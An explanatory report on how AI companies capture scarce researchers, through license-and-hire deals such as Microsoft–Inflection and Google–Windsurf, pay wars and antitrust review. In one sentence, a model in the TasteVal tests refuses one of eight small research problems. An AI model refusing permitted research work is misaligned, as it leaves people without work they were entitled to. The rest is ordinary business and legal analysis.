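# Capturing top AI researchers: acquihires, pay wars and hiring restrictions

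## What is talent capture, and why can a few researchers matter so much?

Talent capture means gaining control over where scarce researchers work, by hiring them, keeping them or blocking their moves. In artificial intelligence (AI), it mostly concerns frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They hope to gain or protect a lead, which is the number of months a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. If a rival could match today's best model in six months, the lead is six months, even if the leader improves further in that time.

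Companies and governments capture talent in three ways. First, a company can take on a whole team at once. In the older form, the acquihire, it buys another company mainly to employ its staff. In the newer license-and-hire deal, it hires a startup's key staff and pays to license its technology without buying the company, as Google did with the chatbot maker Character.AI in 2024. Second, a company can outbid its rivals for individual researchers, as Meta did in 2025 with offers that reportedly reached $100 million or more. Third, employers and governments can restrict researchers' movement. Employers write contracts that slow departures, and governments refuse visas or stop researchers from leaving the country.

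All of this assumes that a handful of people can make a difference to companies that employ thousands and spend billions on computers. Whether that is plausible depends on the work these people do.

### The work

Frontier developers keep most of their methods secret, so one of the fullest public accounts of how a language model is built comes from a smaller organisation, the open-source AI company Hugging Face. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how a team there trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). SmolLM3 is tiny by frontier standards, but building it involved much the same stages as building a frontier model.

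The team begins with the architecture, the model's internal design. It almost always adapts an existing one, because starting from scratch would mean rediscovering every old problem. Alibaba based its first Qwen models on Meta's Llama design, and the Chinese company Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3. The researchers then change one thing at a time and keep a change only if a small experiment shows that it helps. The experiments for SmolLM3 used 100 billion tokens (fragments of words), compared with 11 trillion for the final run.

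Choosing the data works the same way, and intuition is unreliable. The Hugging Face team tried five ratios of two collections of web text before settling on an even split. Published research recommended that computer code make up 25% of the training text. When the team tried this, the model's scores on English tests fell, so it cut the share to 10%. Training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they seem like ideal material.

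The full-size run comes next. For SmolLM3, it occupied 384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for nearly a month. Within hours of the launch, its speed collapsed. The researchers blamed the storage system and moved the data, but the slowdowns persisted. The remaining cause was a data-loading program that they had never used at that scale. A worse problem appeared after the relaunch. The loss curve, the standard gauge of training progress, looked healthy, but a trillion tokens in, the model was scoring below its smaller predecessor at the same stage. The chips that shared the model between them had all started from the same random seed, so parts of the model that should have started out different were correlated. The fix took a few lines of code, and the team restarted the run from the beginning. Hugging Face says the team found the cause within a day of noticing the gap because it had already tested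 everything else.

After this first training, or pretraining, researchers train the model further on example answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better, and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Unexpected problems also appear at this stage. By chatting with half-finished versions of SmolLM3, the team discovered that its own software had deleted every system message (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) from the training data.

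The list of jobs is longer at a frontier developer. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, breaks the work into more than sixty tasks in six categories, including monitoring training runs and restoring the ones that go wrong. Some tasks, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training method, require research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste a little more broadly, to include picking problems and interpreting results, and separates it from implementation, which is writing the code, debugging it and running the experiment.

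Their way of measuring taste helps to explain why a few people might matter so much. They measure it by how much compute, or computing power, a researcher needs to reach a given result. If an expert needs 40 hours on a chip to reach some score and another researcher needs 20, the second has twice the taste. On this definition, taste multiplies the hardware a company already has (strictly, hardware that runs experiments one after another, since a bigger cluster running them side by side gives fewer rounds of learning). According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most compute spending at AI developers pays for experiments, so a modest improvement in judgement, applied to a budget of billions, is worth a lot.

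David Luan, who then ran Amazon's lab for artificial general intelligence, explained in August 2025 on The Verge's *Decoder* podcast (*Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*) why a lab might hire ten excellent researchers instead of a hundred decent ones. In ordinary software, one person can build the save button while another builds cloud storage. A frontier model is a single product, so what one researcher does in pretraining interferes, often unpredictably, with what others do in later training or in making the model run fast. Luan thought this gave the work some of the worst diseconomies of scale he had ever seen, except perhaps in sports teams. Hugging Face also favours very small groups, and estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024.

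### Why the skill stays with people

Much of what these researchers know is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people gain from experience and don't fully write down. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell." AI researchers add to the problem by publishing their successes. Hugging Face complains that technical reports show only what worked and leave out the failed runs and the debugging. It describes training as "learning-by-doing" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

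Chinese researchers speak of a model's "recipe". *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 article on the hiring war from the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), describes the recipe as the size of the model, the proportions of the data, the training route and the crucial tricks. It compares this with the early semiconductor industry, where companies appeared to own a technology that was really in the heads of a few dozen engineers. One complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, sometimes over a hundred million, so a wrong choice of direction can cost far more than several researchers' pay.

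A recipe contains two kinds of knowledge. Some of it is secret but easy to state, such as a data ratio that a researcher could recite in a job interview. Other parts are tacit in Polanyi's sense, meaning they are hard to put into words, such as knowing when to suspect a bug even though the loss curve looks healthy. A rival lab can learn the secrets without hiring anyone, but it usually has to hire the researcher to get the judgement.

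The scarce know-how is the newest, because know-how doesn't stay tacit forever. The *Playbook* is a long attempt to write it down, and if three people can now repeat what was near the frontier in 2024, that is partly because so much of the knowledge has since become public.

### How many people have it?

People learn to run very large training jobs by running them, and few organisations can afford to. Hugging Face's 384 chips were a serious cluster for an open project, but Epoch AI guesses that Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, some 2,600 times as many, though no company devotes all its chips to one run. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic also spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two well-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that only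 about ten notable models would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> training operations by 2026. A small group is in charge of each, and some of the same people will have worked on more than one.

On *Decoder*, Luan gave the estimate that people in this field tend to cite. Asked how many people could plan and carry out the entire training of a frontier model, he said he would trust "probably sub-150" with a giant amount of compute. He said another 500 or so would be extremely valuable alongside them, and agreed that the whole market was probably under 1,000 people.

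This number is a rough estimate. Luan gave it as an unprepared answer in an interview, said the count depends on how generous one wants to be, and counted people he himself would trust. He also had a stake in the subject. He had moved to Amazon with most of the technical team of his startup, Adept, in one of the first license-and-hire deals, and he was arguing that the prices for such people were rational. A second estimate shows how much the definition matters. A headhunter quoted by Wallstreetcn put the number of people able to lead large-scale pretraining at 200 in China alone, which is hard to reconcile with 150 for the whole world. The evidence supports little more than an estimate of hundreds, probably not thousands.

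The pool can also grow faster than its size suggests. Luan pointed out that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. A newcomer from physics or quantitative finance can become very useful quickly, provided that a couple of colleagues have already learned the lessons of earlier training runs. If that is right, the bottleneck is partly the number of jobs that let people work beside experienced colleagues and practise on a big cluster. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will have passed the 10<sup>26</sup> mark by 2030, which would mean many more such jobs, although the frontier will have moved well beyond that mark by then.

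A different, much larger group often goes by a similar name. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang measure "elite" AI talent by who publishes at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors, more than 25 times Luan's widest count. Ma and Yang sampled over 10,000 of these authors and found 41% working in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% in the United States, down from 46%. Peking University topped their ranking of institutions, which Google had led in 2022.

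Those are good figures for many kinds of published research, including work on making models smaller and cheaper, but they do not show where the people who can run a giant training job work. They count a doctoral student with one accepted paper and leave out a pretraining lead whose employer forbids publication. The two groups are connected, because recruiters search conference author lists for candidates. But a country could gain thousands of authors without gaining anyone Luan would trust with the cluster, and a company could be seriously harmed by losing ten people who barely appear in the conference data.

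### Using a researcher and denying one to rivals

A company may capture talent to use a researcher's work or to keep that work from a competitor. Denial value is what the company gains because a rival does not get the researcher, apart from anything the researcher produces. In principle, it can justify a hire that would otherwise make no sense.

Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) show how in *Startup Acquisitions*, using a simple economic model. Two firms compete in one market and a startup operates in an unrelated one, which rules out the usual suspicion that a buyer wants to eliminate a future competitor. Each firm is either a good or a bad match for the startup's team, and only that firm knows which. The firm and the team are worth more together than apart if the match is good, and less if it is bad. One firm bids first.

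Suppose the first bidder is a bad match. Hiring the team will cost it some amount *L*, compared with leaving the team alone. If it holds back, however, there is a probability *λ* that the other firm is a good match, hires the team and becomes a stronger competitor, which would cost the first bidder *D* in lost profit. So it hires the team whenever

*λ* × *D* > *L*.

In a hypothetical example, a firm would lose $10 million by hiring a team, but there is a one-in-four chance that a rival would otherwise use the team to take $60 million of the firm's profit. The hire is still worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of $15 million, but the team ends up where it is less productive. The firm could license a patent to a rival with a better use for it, and both would gain, but it can't license out employees in that way, so the best it can do is try to stop them from leaving.

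Benkert and colleagues find that hoarding is most likely where there are few competitors, particularly where a dominant firm faces a challenger. Frontier AI seems to fit that description. But the effect weakens when firms bid at the same time or when the startup can bargain hard, and it depends on one firm spotting the team before the others do. That fits an obscure startup better than a famous researcher with several offers, whose price will already reflect the harm each bidder fears if a rival hires them.

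There is little direct evidence that companies lure researchers away to weaken rivals, since few would admit to it. The frankest account is in the article that Wallstreetcn carried. An unnamed employee of a large Chinese technology company told the news outlet 36Kr that the company had identified a rival's ten most important people and was trying to get all of them to leave. It preferred to hire them, but if they refused, it would encourage them to found startups and help them find investors. Those founders would do no work for the company, so its only gain would be a weaker rival. In the same article, an employee of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, said the company deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas, so that if a competitor takes one, the other can fill the gap.

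Whatever the motive, the spending is worthwhile only if it gives a company a lasting lead over its rivals, and there are reasons to doubt that the lead lasts long. Epoch AI argues that compute is the biggest factor in determining who can compete at the frontier, and that clever methods probably can't make up for having a tenth as much. Luan believed in small elite teams, but he also thought that each change in how developers train models makes some of the incumbents' expertise a hindrance and gives newcomers an opening.

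How much top researchers matter could also change as AI takes over the research. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, with a separate AI agent doing all the coding, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 worked on seven small research problems (it refused an eighth) and designed experiments about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt. Those problems ran on a single chip and gave quick feedback, unlike the giant runs on which Luan's 150 people built their reputations. If such skill carries over to that scale, their judgement could become less scarce. It could also become more valuable, if a few people end up directing far more research than any human team could carry out.

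## How does a company hire a startup's team without buying the startup?

Until about 2024, a technology company that wanted another company's whole team usually bought the company. Google's 2012 purchase of Sparrow, which made email software, was a typical acquihire. It soon became clear that the product had no future at Google, so Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012) asked why Google had bought Sparrow at all.

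The practice looked strangest in California, where it was most common. The state generally refuses to enforce noncompetes, contract terms that bar employees from joining a competitor for a set time after they leave. So, as Fortune's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012) pointed out, a large company could usually have hired the engineers directly, without owing the startup's investors anything.

The law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky argue in *Acqui-hiring* (2013) that engineers sell their startup to a new employer, rather than quit to join it, mainly for the sake of their reputation. In Silicon Valley, an engineer who sells a startup to Google gains much more prestige than one who quits a startup to work there, even if both end up in the same job. Engineers also want to stay on good terms with venture capitalists, who fund startups in exchange for shares, because they may need money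 for another company one day. Quitting would leave those investors with shares in a company that has lost its team. Tax is another reason to sell, since the United States usually taxes money received for shares more lightly than salary. But tax is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because buying the company means paying the investors as well, and the buyer could have spent that money on higher salaries.

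The hardest part of the negotiation is dividing the price between the engineers and the investors. In 2013, Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for this, but predicted that investors would come to expect their money back. Their prediction has held up fairly well in deals that hire a team without buying the startup, which hardly existed at the time.

### The parts of the deal

In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer hires a startup's engineers and pays the startup they leave. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) calls this a "pracquisition" because the result is practically an acquisition. Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024 through its deal with Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated, and its *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the contracts in unusual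 detail, though the sums are blacked out.

The deal began when Microsoft made job offers to individual employees. Almost the whole team accepted, including two of the three founders. Mustafa Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft told the CMA that the offers did not depend on one another and that it had set no minimum number of acceptances.

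Alongside the offers, Microsoft bought a license to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement. Inflection still owned the technology and, because the license was non-exclusive, could license it to others. Inflection and its shareholders waived any claim against Microsoft for recruiting the staff. Microsoft also increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and agreed to lend back some of the people it had hired, because Inflection's new staff needed their help.

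The startup then pays its investors and carries on under new managers. Inflection announced a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day the deal became public, and shifted its focus from consumers to business customers. Five months later it limited free use of Pi to save computing power.

Because nobody buys the company, there is no merger agreement to negotiate. The deal also usually avoids premerger review, the US requirement to notify the government of large acquisitions and wait before closing. Avoiding regulators was the usual explanation for the deals of 2024. But Dotan and Newcomer (2025) argue in *Windsurf's Double Deal Marks a New Frontier for M&A* that speed had become a reason in itself by the summer of 2025, when Meta's hiring spree made every week of delay look risky.

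The structure also lets a buyer leave behind what it doesn't want. A Silicon Valley lawyer told Dotan and Newcomer that an acquired company can come with incompatible or inferior technology. Microsoft similarly told the CMA that it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for a second one or for Pi's users and trademark.

### Why pay for a license?

Even a buyer that wants only the people has a reason to pay for the license, which is partly meant to protect it from being sued by the startup. Engineers who leave can hardly avoid using some of what they learned there, and the startup still owns its code, patents and trade secrets. Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the license so that its new employees could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit.

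The founders also need protection. They and the other directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interests, and angry investors could easily bring a claim against a chief executive who leads the staff to a new employer in return for a large pay package. Hutchinson argues that the license fee in effect buys off these claims. The fee gives the investors something and lets the board describe the arrangement as an ordinary commercial sale of technology.

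The technology is sometimes useful too. Microsoft's license allowed it to sell Inflection's models through its cloud service. But after Google's deal with Character.AI, people working on AI at Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that they did not know what the company would do with the licensed technology (quoted in Hutchinson). The CMA thought such intellectual property was unlikely to keep its value without a skilled team to develop it. If so, the startup's right to license the same technology to other companies isn't worth much.

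### Who paid Inflection's investors?

Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million, as The Information first reported, of which $620 million was for the license and about $30 million was for the waiver. That does not include pay for the people it hired. According to Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*, Suleyman's package included Microsoft shares he would receive over ten years, and a source with direct knowledge put the whole deal's cost at more than $1 billion.

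The investors reportedly did better than the fee alone would allow. Those in an early round of $225 million were to get back 1.5 times their money, and those in a $1.3 billion round in 2023 were to get back 1.1 times theirs:

1.5 × $225 million + 1.1 × $1,300 million = $1,767.5 million.

Microsoft's $650 million covers little more than a third of this and leaves a gap of about $1.12 billion.

Most of the difference probably came from the investors' own money. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reports that Inflection would pay them from its gains and its cash on hand, and according to The Information, it had probably spent little of the $1.3 billion it had raised only nine months earlier. Inflection had raised $1.525 billion in the two rounds, so it could have covered the difference in cash only if it had spent no more than about $410 million, and it would then have had almost nothing left to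 run on.

That is a small budget for a company with one of the world's largest computing clusters. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *This is Expensive Coffee*, suspected that some of the investment had come as cloud computing credit, which Inflection could not have paid out as a dividend. There may have been other sources of money. The South China Morning Post reported that Inflection was asking CoreWeave, its cloud provider, for a partial refund. The CMA found that Microsoft had also gained access to Inflection's computing clusters, on terms the CMA did not publish.

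An internal document seen by Fast Company put the expected cost of buying back shares at $380 million, with shareholders receiving $1.50 for every dollar of equity. That total is close to the $337.5 million due to the early investors, so it may cover only their payout. It is still unclear how the later investors were to get $1.43 billion, and whether they received all of it in cash.

Reid Hoffman had an interest on nearly every side of the deal. He had co-founded Inflection and invested in it, and he also sat on Microsoft's board (Fortune, 2024). Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* reports that he assured investors of a "good outcome" and expected more to come, which suggests that the investors kept a stake in what remained of Inflection.

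### The deals since then

The table lists the best-known deals of 2024 and 2025. The companies announced few of the prices, so most of the figures come from press reports.

| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | What the buyer got | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million, plus pay | Almost all of about 70 staff | Non-exclusive license to its models | A company serving businesses, under a new chief executive |
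| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Not announced | Co-founders and much of the core engineering team | License to its models | A company under new management |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Co-founder Noam Shazeer and other key staff | License to its technology | The chatbot business |
| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | About $400 million | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff | Non-exclusive license to its robotics models | Most of the staff and the existing customers |
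| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14 billion | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and some colleagues | 49% of the shares | The data-labelling business |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion, including pay | Chief executive, a co-founder and a small group | Non-exclusive license to its technology | About 250 staff, the product and the customers |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica, September 2025 | Over $900 million in cash and shares | Chief executive Rochan Sankar and other key staff | License to its chip-networking technology | The company and its other staff |
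| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and others | Non-exclusive license to its chip technology | A cloud service under a new chief executive |

The prices are not comparable. Google's payment for Windsurf includes several years of pay for the people it hired, while Microsoft's payment to Inflection doesn't. Meta's payment bought nearly half of a company with a large business, so dividing it by the number of people who moved would be a poor estimate of what Meta thought they were worth. Nvidia's two deals were with makers of chips and networking equipment, so the method has spread beyond companies that train models.

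The share of staff who moved varies even more. Microsoft took nearly everyone at Inflection, so few employees were left behind to complain. Google took a small group from Windsurf and left a working business without its leaders.

Scale AI's deal differs from the others because Meta took a large stake. Hutchinson considers this friendlier to investors, since owning 49% of the company gives Meta a financial reason to keep it alive. But Scale sold training data to Meta's competitors, who did not want Meta to learn what they were buying. Google, Scale's largest customer, and OpenAI both ended their contracts, according to Siegel Singh (2026) in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*. Scale laid off about 200 people the month after the deal.

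### Windsurf

Windsurf made an AI tool for writing software. Two classmates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded it in 2021 under the name Codeium, and by the spring of 2025 it was preparing to sell to OpenAI for about $3 billion. The sale would have given Microsoft, as OpenAI's partner, access to Windsurf's technology, and Microsoft sold a competing product, GitHub Copilot. Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025) attributes the collapse of the sale largely to concerns over that access.

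OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate with Windsurf ran out in July. On 11 July, Google said that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of colleagues to work at Google DeepMind. It also said that it was taking no stake in the company. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reported a price of $2.4 billion.

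About 250 employees were not part of the deal, according to *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* (Garfinkle, 2025). What they stood to lose depended on the terms of their shares. A startup usually promises its employees shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees earn these over several years, on a schedule called vesting, and typically earn none until they have worked there for a year. Suppose two engineers have identical four-year packages, but one joined 13 months before such a deal and the other 11 months before. The first has earned about a quarter of her shares, while the second has earned none.

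When one company buys another, it has to deal with all of these promises. It pays for the vested shares and often replaces the unvested ones with cash or its own shares, because it wants the staff to stay. Under a license-and-hire deal, the money goes to the startup, which may pass it on to shareholders as a dividend. *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* (Walker, 2025) explains that employees who have not yet used their options to buy shares get no dividend, because they are not shareholders.

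Reports of who would be paid changed by the day. Walker, who works at Carta, which keeps share records for startups, wrote on the Sunday that employees with vested shares would be paid after all (*Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*). But most employees had been at Windsurf for less than a year, and it was still unclear whether they would receive anything.

Jeff Wang, previously the head of business, now ran the company. He told Axios that people were crying. Dotan and Newcomer heard that Windsurf employees approached two AI startups about a purchase that weekend. Both startups declined.

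On Monday, Cognition, the maker of a coding agent called Devin, announced that it was buying what remained of Windsurf. According to McKay's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*, the business had $82 million in annual revenue and more than 350 corporate customers. Every employee would share in the proceeds, even recent recruits, because Cognition waived the one-year minimum and accelerated vesting. Wang remembers the staff applauding for several minutes.

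The employees whom Google left behind did reasonably well, but only because a second buyer appeared within three days. Cognition had a reason to be generous, since it was buying a product that these people knew how to run and sell. A research startup that had no revenue and had lost its researchers would have offered a buyer much less.

The episode angered many people in Silicon Valley. Spenser Skates, chief executive of the software company Amplitude, compared Windsurf's leaders to a captain abandoning ship, and told Garfinkle that job applicants should ask founders whether they plan to leave. The advice is sensible, but a founder's answer isn't binding. Henry Shi, who co-founded the company Super.com, doubted that early employees had the bargaining power to demand a stronger commitment.

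### What investors can do about it

Investors have more bargaining power, and so far most of them have got their money back. Adept's investors put in $414 million and recovered it with no profit. Inflection's investors reportedly got 1.1 or 1.5 times their money, and Character.AI's got about 2.5 times. These returns are close to the norm that Coyle and Polsky predicted, but poor by the standards of venture capital, where a few enormous successes have to pay for many failures. Some of Inflection's backers had hoped it might one day be worth $1 trillion.

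Late investors do worst because they bought their shares near the company's peak price. Getting their money back quickly partly makes up for this. A return of 1.1 times after nine months is about 14% a year, which is respectable if the fund can reinvest the money.

Hutchinson suggests four terms that investors could demand in advance.

The simplest protection for investors is a larger liquidation preference, the amount they receive before other shareholders get anything. It normally equals what they put in. Suppose investors put $200 million into a startup for 40% of its shares, and the startup later distributes a license fee of $300 million. With the normal preference, the investors take $200 million and everyone else shares $100 million. If they had negotiated a preference of twice their investment, or $400 million, they would take the whole $300 million. The founders might not mind very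 much, as they would have well-paid jobs at the company that hired them, but the employees left behind would lose the most.

A preference is also useless unless the contract counts the deal as a sale, and standard contracts may not. Hutchinson therefore proposes a trigger clause that would let investors start an auction of the whole company if someone offered a license-and-hire deal that would leave them with less than an agreed return. An auction might also have helped Windsurf's employees, because a buyer of the whole company would have had to deal with their shares. But it would take time, and the buyer is trying to save time.

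The other two proposals deal more directly with the founders' departure. In the first, investors could ask for a veto over any transaction that has the effect of a sale, though it would apply only to the license and the waiver and could not stop a founder from resigning. The veto would still be useful, because a buyer that wants protection from lawsuits needs the company's signature, but investors who asked for too much might see the team leave and get nothing. In the second, founders would sign an income-share agreement promising investors part of their future earnings, much as an actor pays an agent. This fits the economics best, since the investors are betting on the people. It may also be the hardest to get, because any founder good enough for investors to want such a contract can probably raise money without signing one.

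### Are these deals a rescue?

The best argument for license-and-hire deals is that many of these startups had no future on their own. Inflection had about 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Siegler estimated were worth about $660 million. That was an enormous number of chips in 2023, but two years later it was a small fraction of what Anthropic had. Inflection would have had to raise many times the $1.5 billion it had already raised, and it had little to show new investors. The CMA found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits to chatbots and, unlike many competitors, had failed to build or keep an audience. At Microsoft, the same researchers could continue developing consumer AI on chips that Microsoft paid for.

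Some of this comes from people defending the deal to a regulator, but the CMA itself made the finding about Pi's audience. Without the deal, Inflection might well have declined slowly, lost its staff one by one and paid its investors much less. The Windsurf deal is harder to describe as a rescue, because the company had customers and revenue, and OpenAI had been willing to pay $3 billion for all of it.

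Even where a startup does need rescuing, an ordinary acquisition would give its researchers the same access to chips and would pay the other employees too. The case for hiring the team without buying the company therefore depends on speed. Hutchinson cites research showing that significant US merger investigations now take nearly a year on average, and the government may then still try to block the sale. A startup that spends tens of millions of dollars a month might run out of money before the process ends. This argument is strongest for startups that train their own models and have little revenue.

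Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, argues that in the longer term fewer talented people will join startups if founders can leave with most of the gains, and that venture capitalists will have less reason to fund these companies. Early employees who make money from a sale often use it to start companies, as former PayPal employees did in the 2000s, and she expects fewer to be able to do so. She offers no figures on funding or recruitment to support these predictions. Investors had not lost interest by the summer of 2025. Fortune's *The exclusivity on OpenAI's $3 billion acquisition for coding startup Windsurf* (2025) reports that Cursor, one of Windsurf's main competitors, had just raised $900 million at a valuation of $9 billion. Her concern about employees is more convincing, because they cannot spread their risk over dozens of startups as a venture fund can.

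## Can competition authorities stop license-and-hire deals?

In the US, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 determines whether companies must notify the government before closing a license-and-hire deal, and Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 determines whether the deal unlawfully reduces competition. A deal can break either law without breaking the other, so one that didn't have to be reported can still be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice enforce both laws.

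In 2026, premerger review generally applies to acquisitions of shares or assets worth more than $133.9 million. For smaller deals above that threshold, whether the companies must notify the agencies also depends on their size. The agencies have up to 30 days to review a deal before it closes, or longer if they request more information. Microsoft's $650 million payment to Inflection was nearly five times the 2026 threshold, but neither company filed a notice. That was allowed only if Microsoft had not acquired Inflection's shares or assets. Section 7 also covers only acquisitions, so the meaning of "assets" affects both whether companies must file and whether Section 7 applies.

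### Can a license or a team be an asset?

Under their 2017 guidelines, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treat a company that obtains an exclusive license much like one that buys the technology outright, because nobody else can then use it. The FTC also has a specific rule for exclusive rights to drug patents, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2015.

Most of the AI licenses are non-exclusive. The agencies can still treat a license as exclusive if it is exclusive in practice, for example because the startup has stopped using the technology itself. But Inflection kept the rights to its models and, after the deal, turned to selling its technology to businesses. Fridman (2026), in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, sees another problem with relying on the license, which is that Microsoft could easily have assigned less of its payment to the license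 and more to Inflection's promise not to sue.

Fridman argues that the agencies should focus on the know-how that moves with the staff. When they allow a merger on condition that the companies sell part of the business, their orders often list know-how among the assets to be sold. One order, in a case about the food distributor US Foods, defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". She reasons that if a company can sell such knowledge, another company can acquire it.

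The argument is reasonable, but no court has settled it. Many of those orders are settlements, and a company that wants its merger approved has little reason to argue about definitions. None of the orders has treated the employees themselves as assets. Older case law supports the argument somewhat. A federal court in New York said in 1960 that "acquire" and "assets" in Section 7 were not technical terms and covered a broad range of transactions.

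A rule requiring companies to notify the government of license-and-hire deals should not apply every time they hire an engineer. To tell them apart, Fridman suggests looking at how much money changed hands, what share of the staff moved, and whether the buyer took over the startup's work while the startup turned to something else. The Inflection deal fits all three criteria. The Windsurf deal is harder to classify because Google hired only a small group and the product stayed on sale.

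Under a rule against avoidance, the agencies must also disregard any device that companies use to escape notification and judge the substance of the deal. In 2019 they used the rule against Canon and Toshiba. Toshiba had sold the voting shares of a subsidiary to a specially created company for $900 and sold Canon a single non-voting share for about $6 billion. Canon would take full control later. The two companies paid $5 million to settle.

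The rule is less useful against license-and-hire deals than it was against Canon. Canon was plainly buying a company, so the agencies found an ordinary acquisition once they ignored the odd share arrangement. If they ignore the form of Microsoft's deal, they find a license and a team that changed employers, and they still have to show that this amounts to acquiring assets. Proof that the companies wanted to avoid review would not be enough by itself.

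### What have US authorities done?

The FTC opened an investigation of the Inflection deal in June 2024 and an informal inquiry into Amazon's deal with Adept the following month. By May 2025, the Department of Justice was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. According to Fridman, the FTC had still published no findings on Inflection in May 2026, almost two years into its investigation.

In January 2026, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was looking at whether companies should have reported these deals to the agency and whether some had broken the avoidance rule. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) reports that he ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" but said the FTC might issue guidance in the coming months.

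On 4 February, a group of senators wrote to both agencies, asking them to scrutinise the deals and block or reverse any that broke the law. The U.S. Senate letter (2026) called Meta's deal with Scale AI, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq "de facto mergers". The senators were most worried about Nvidia, which already dominates the market for chips that train AI models. Groq makes chips for running finished models, a market where Nvidia has more to gain.

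In March, a senior member of the FTC's antitrust staff said that these deals clearly involve acquiring assets (Koenig, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, 2026). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). Companies can take these remarks as a warning, but a judge would not have to agree with them.

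FTC commissioner Mark Meador raised a different concern, that firms might acquire talent "to preempt rivals from accessing it" rather than to use it productively (quoted in the law firm Torys's quarterly, 2026). This is the denial value in Benkert and colleagues' model. It would be a stronger ground for action than a missing form, because it explains how a hire could harm competition. But it would be harder to prove, since a buyer can almost always find the researchers something useful to do.

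The law was still unsettled in September 2026. *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework*, published that month by the National Association of Attorneys General, states only that license-and-hire deals "may" fall outside the notification rules. State attorneys general can also bring Section 7 cases, so a challenge need not come from the federal government.

### Three authorities called it a merger

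European authorities took up the question sooner. Britain's CMA, Germany's cartel office and the European Commission all examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection and concluded that it was a kind of merger, but none of them stopped it.

The CMA published the most detailed reasoning. The test in British law is whether two "enterprises" have come under common control, where an enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business. A buyer that acquires equipment and hires staff separately on the open market has not acquired an enterprise. Microsoft argued that this described its own case, because each employee had accepted a separate offer and Inflection still controlled its products.

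The CMA replied that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring seventy people who had never worked together. The team brought shared know-how, established projects and its own ways of working, and could continue developing consumer AI immediately. The CMA thought the team and its know-how would have been enough even without the license. It also noted that the job offers were conditional on Inflection's promise not to sue, which made the offers look less like ordinary recruitment.

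The CMA established that it could review the deal, then cleared it. It treated OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because Microsoft's investment gave it influence over OpenAI. On that basis, the combined group had between 60% and 70% of UK web visits to a selection of 14 chatbots, but Inflection's Pi contributed less than 5% and ranked tenth. Competitors told the CMA that they did not see Pi as much of a threat, and they could copy most of the features Inflection was developing if users turned out to want them.

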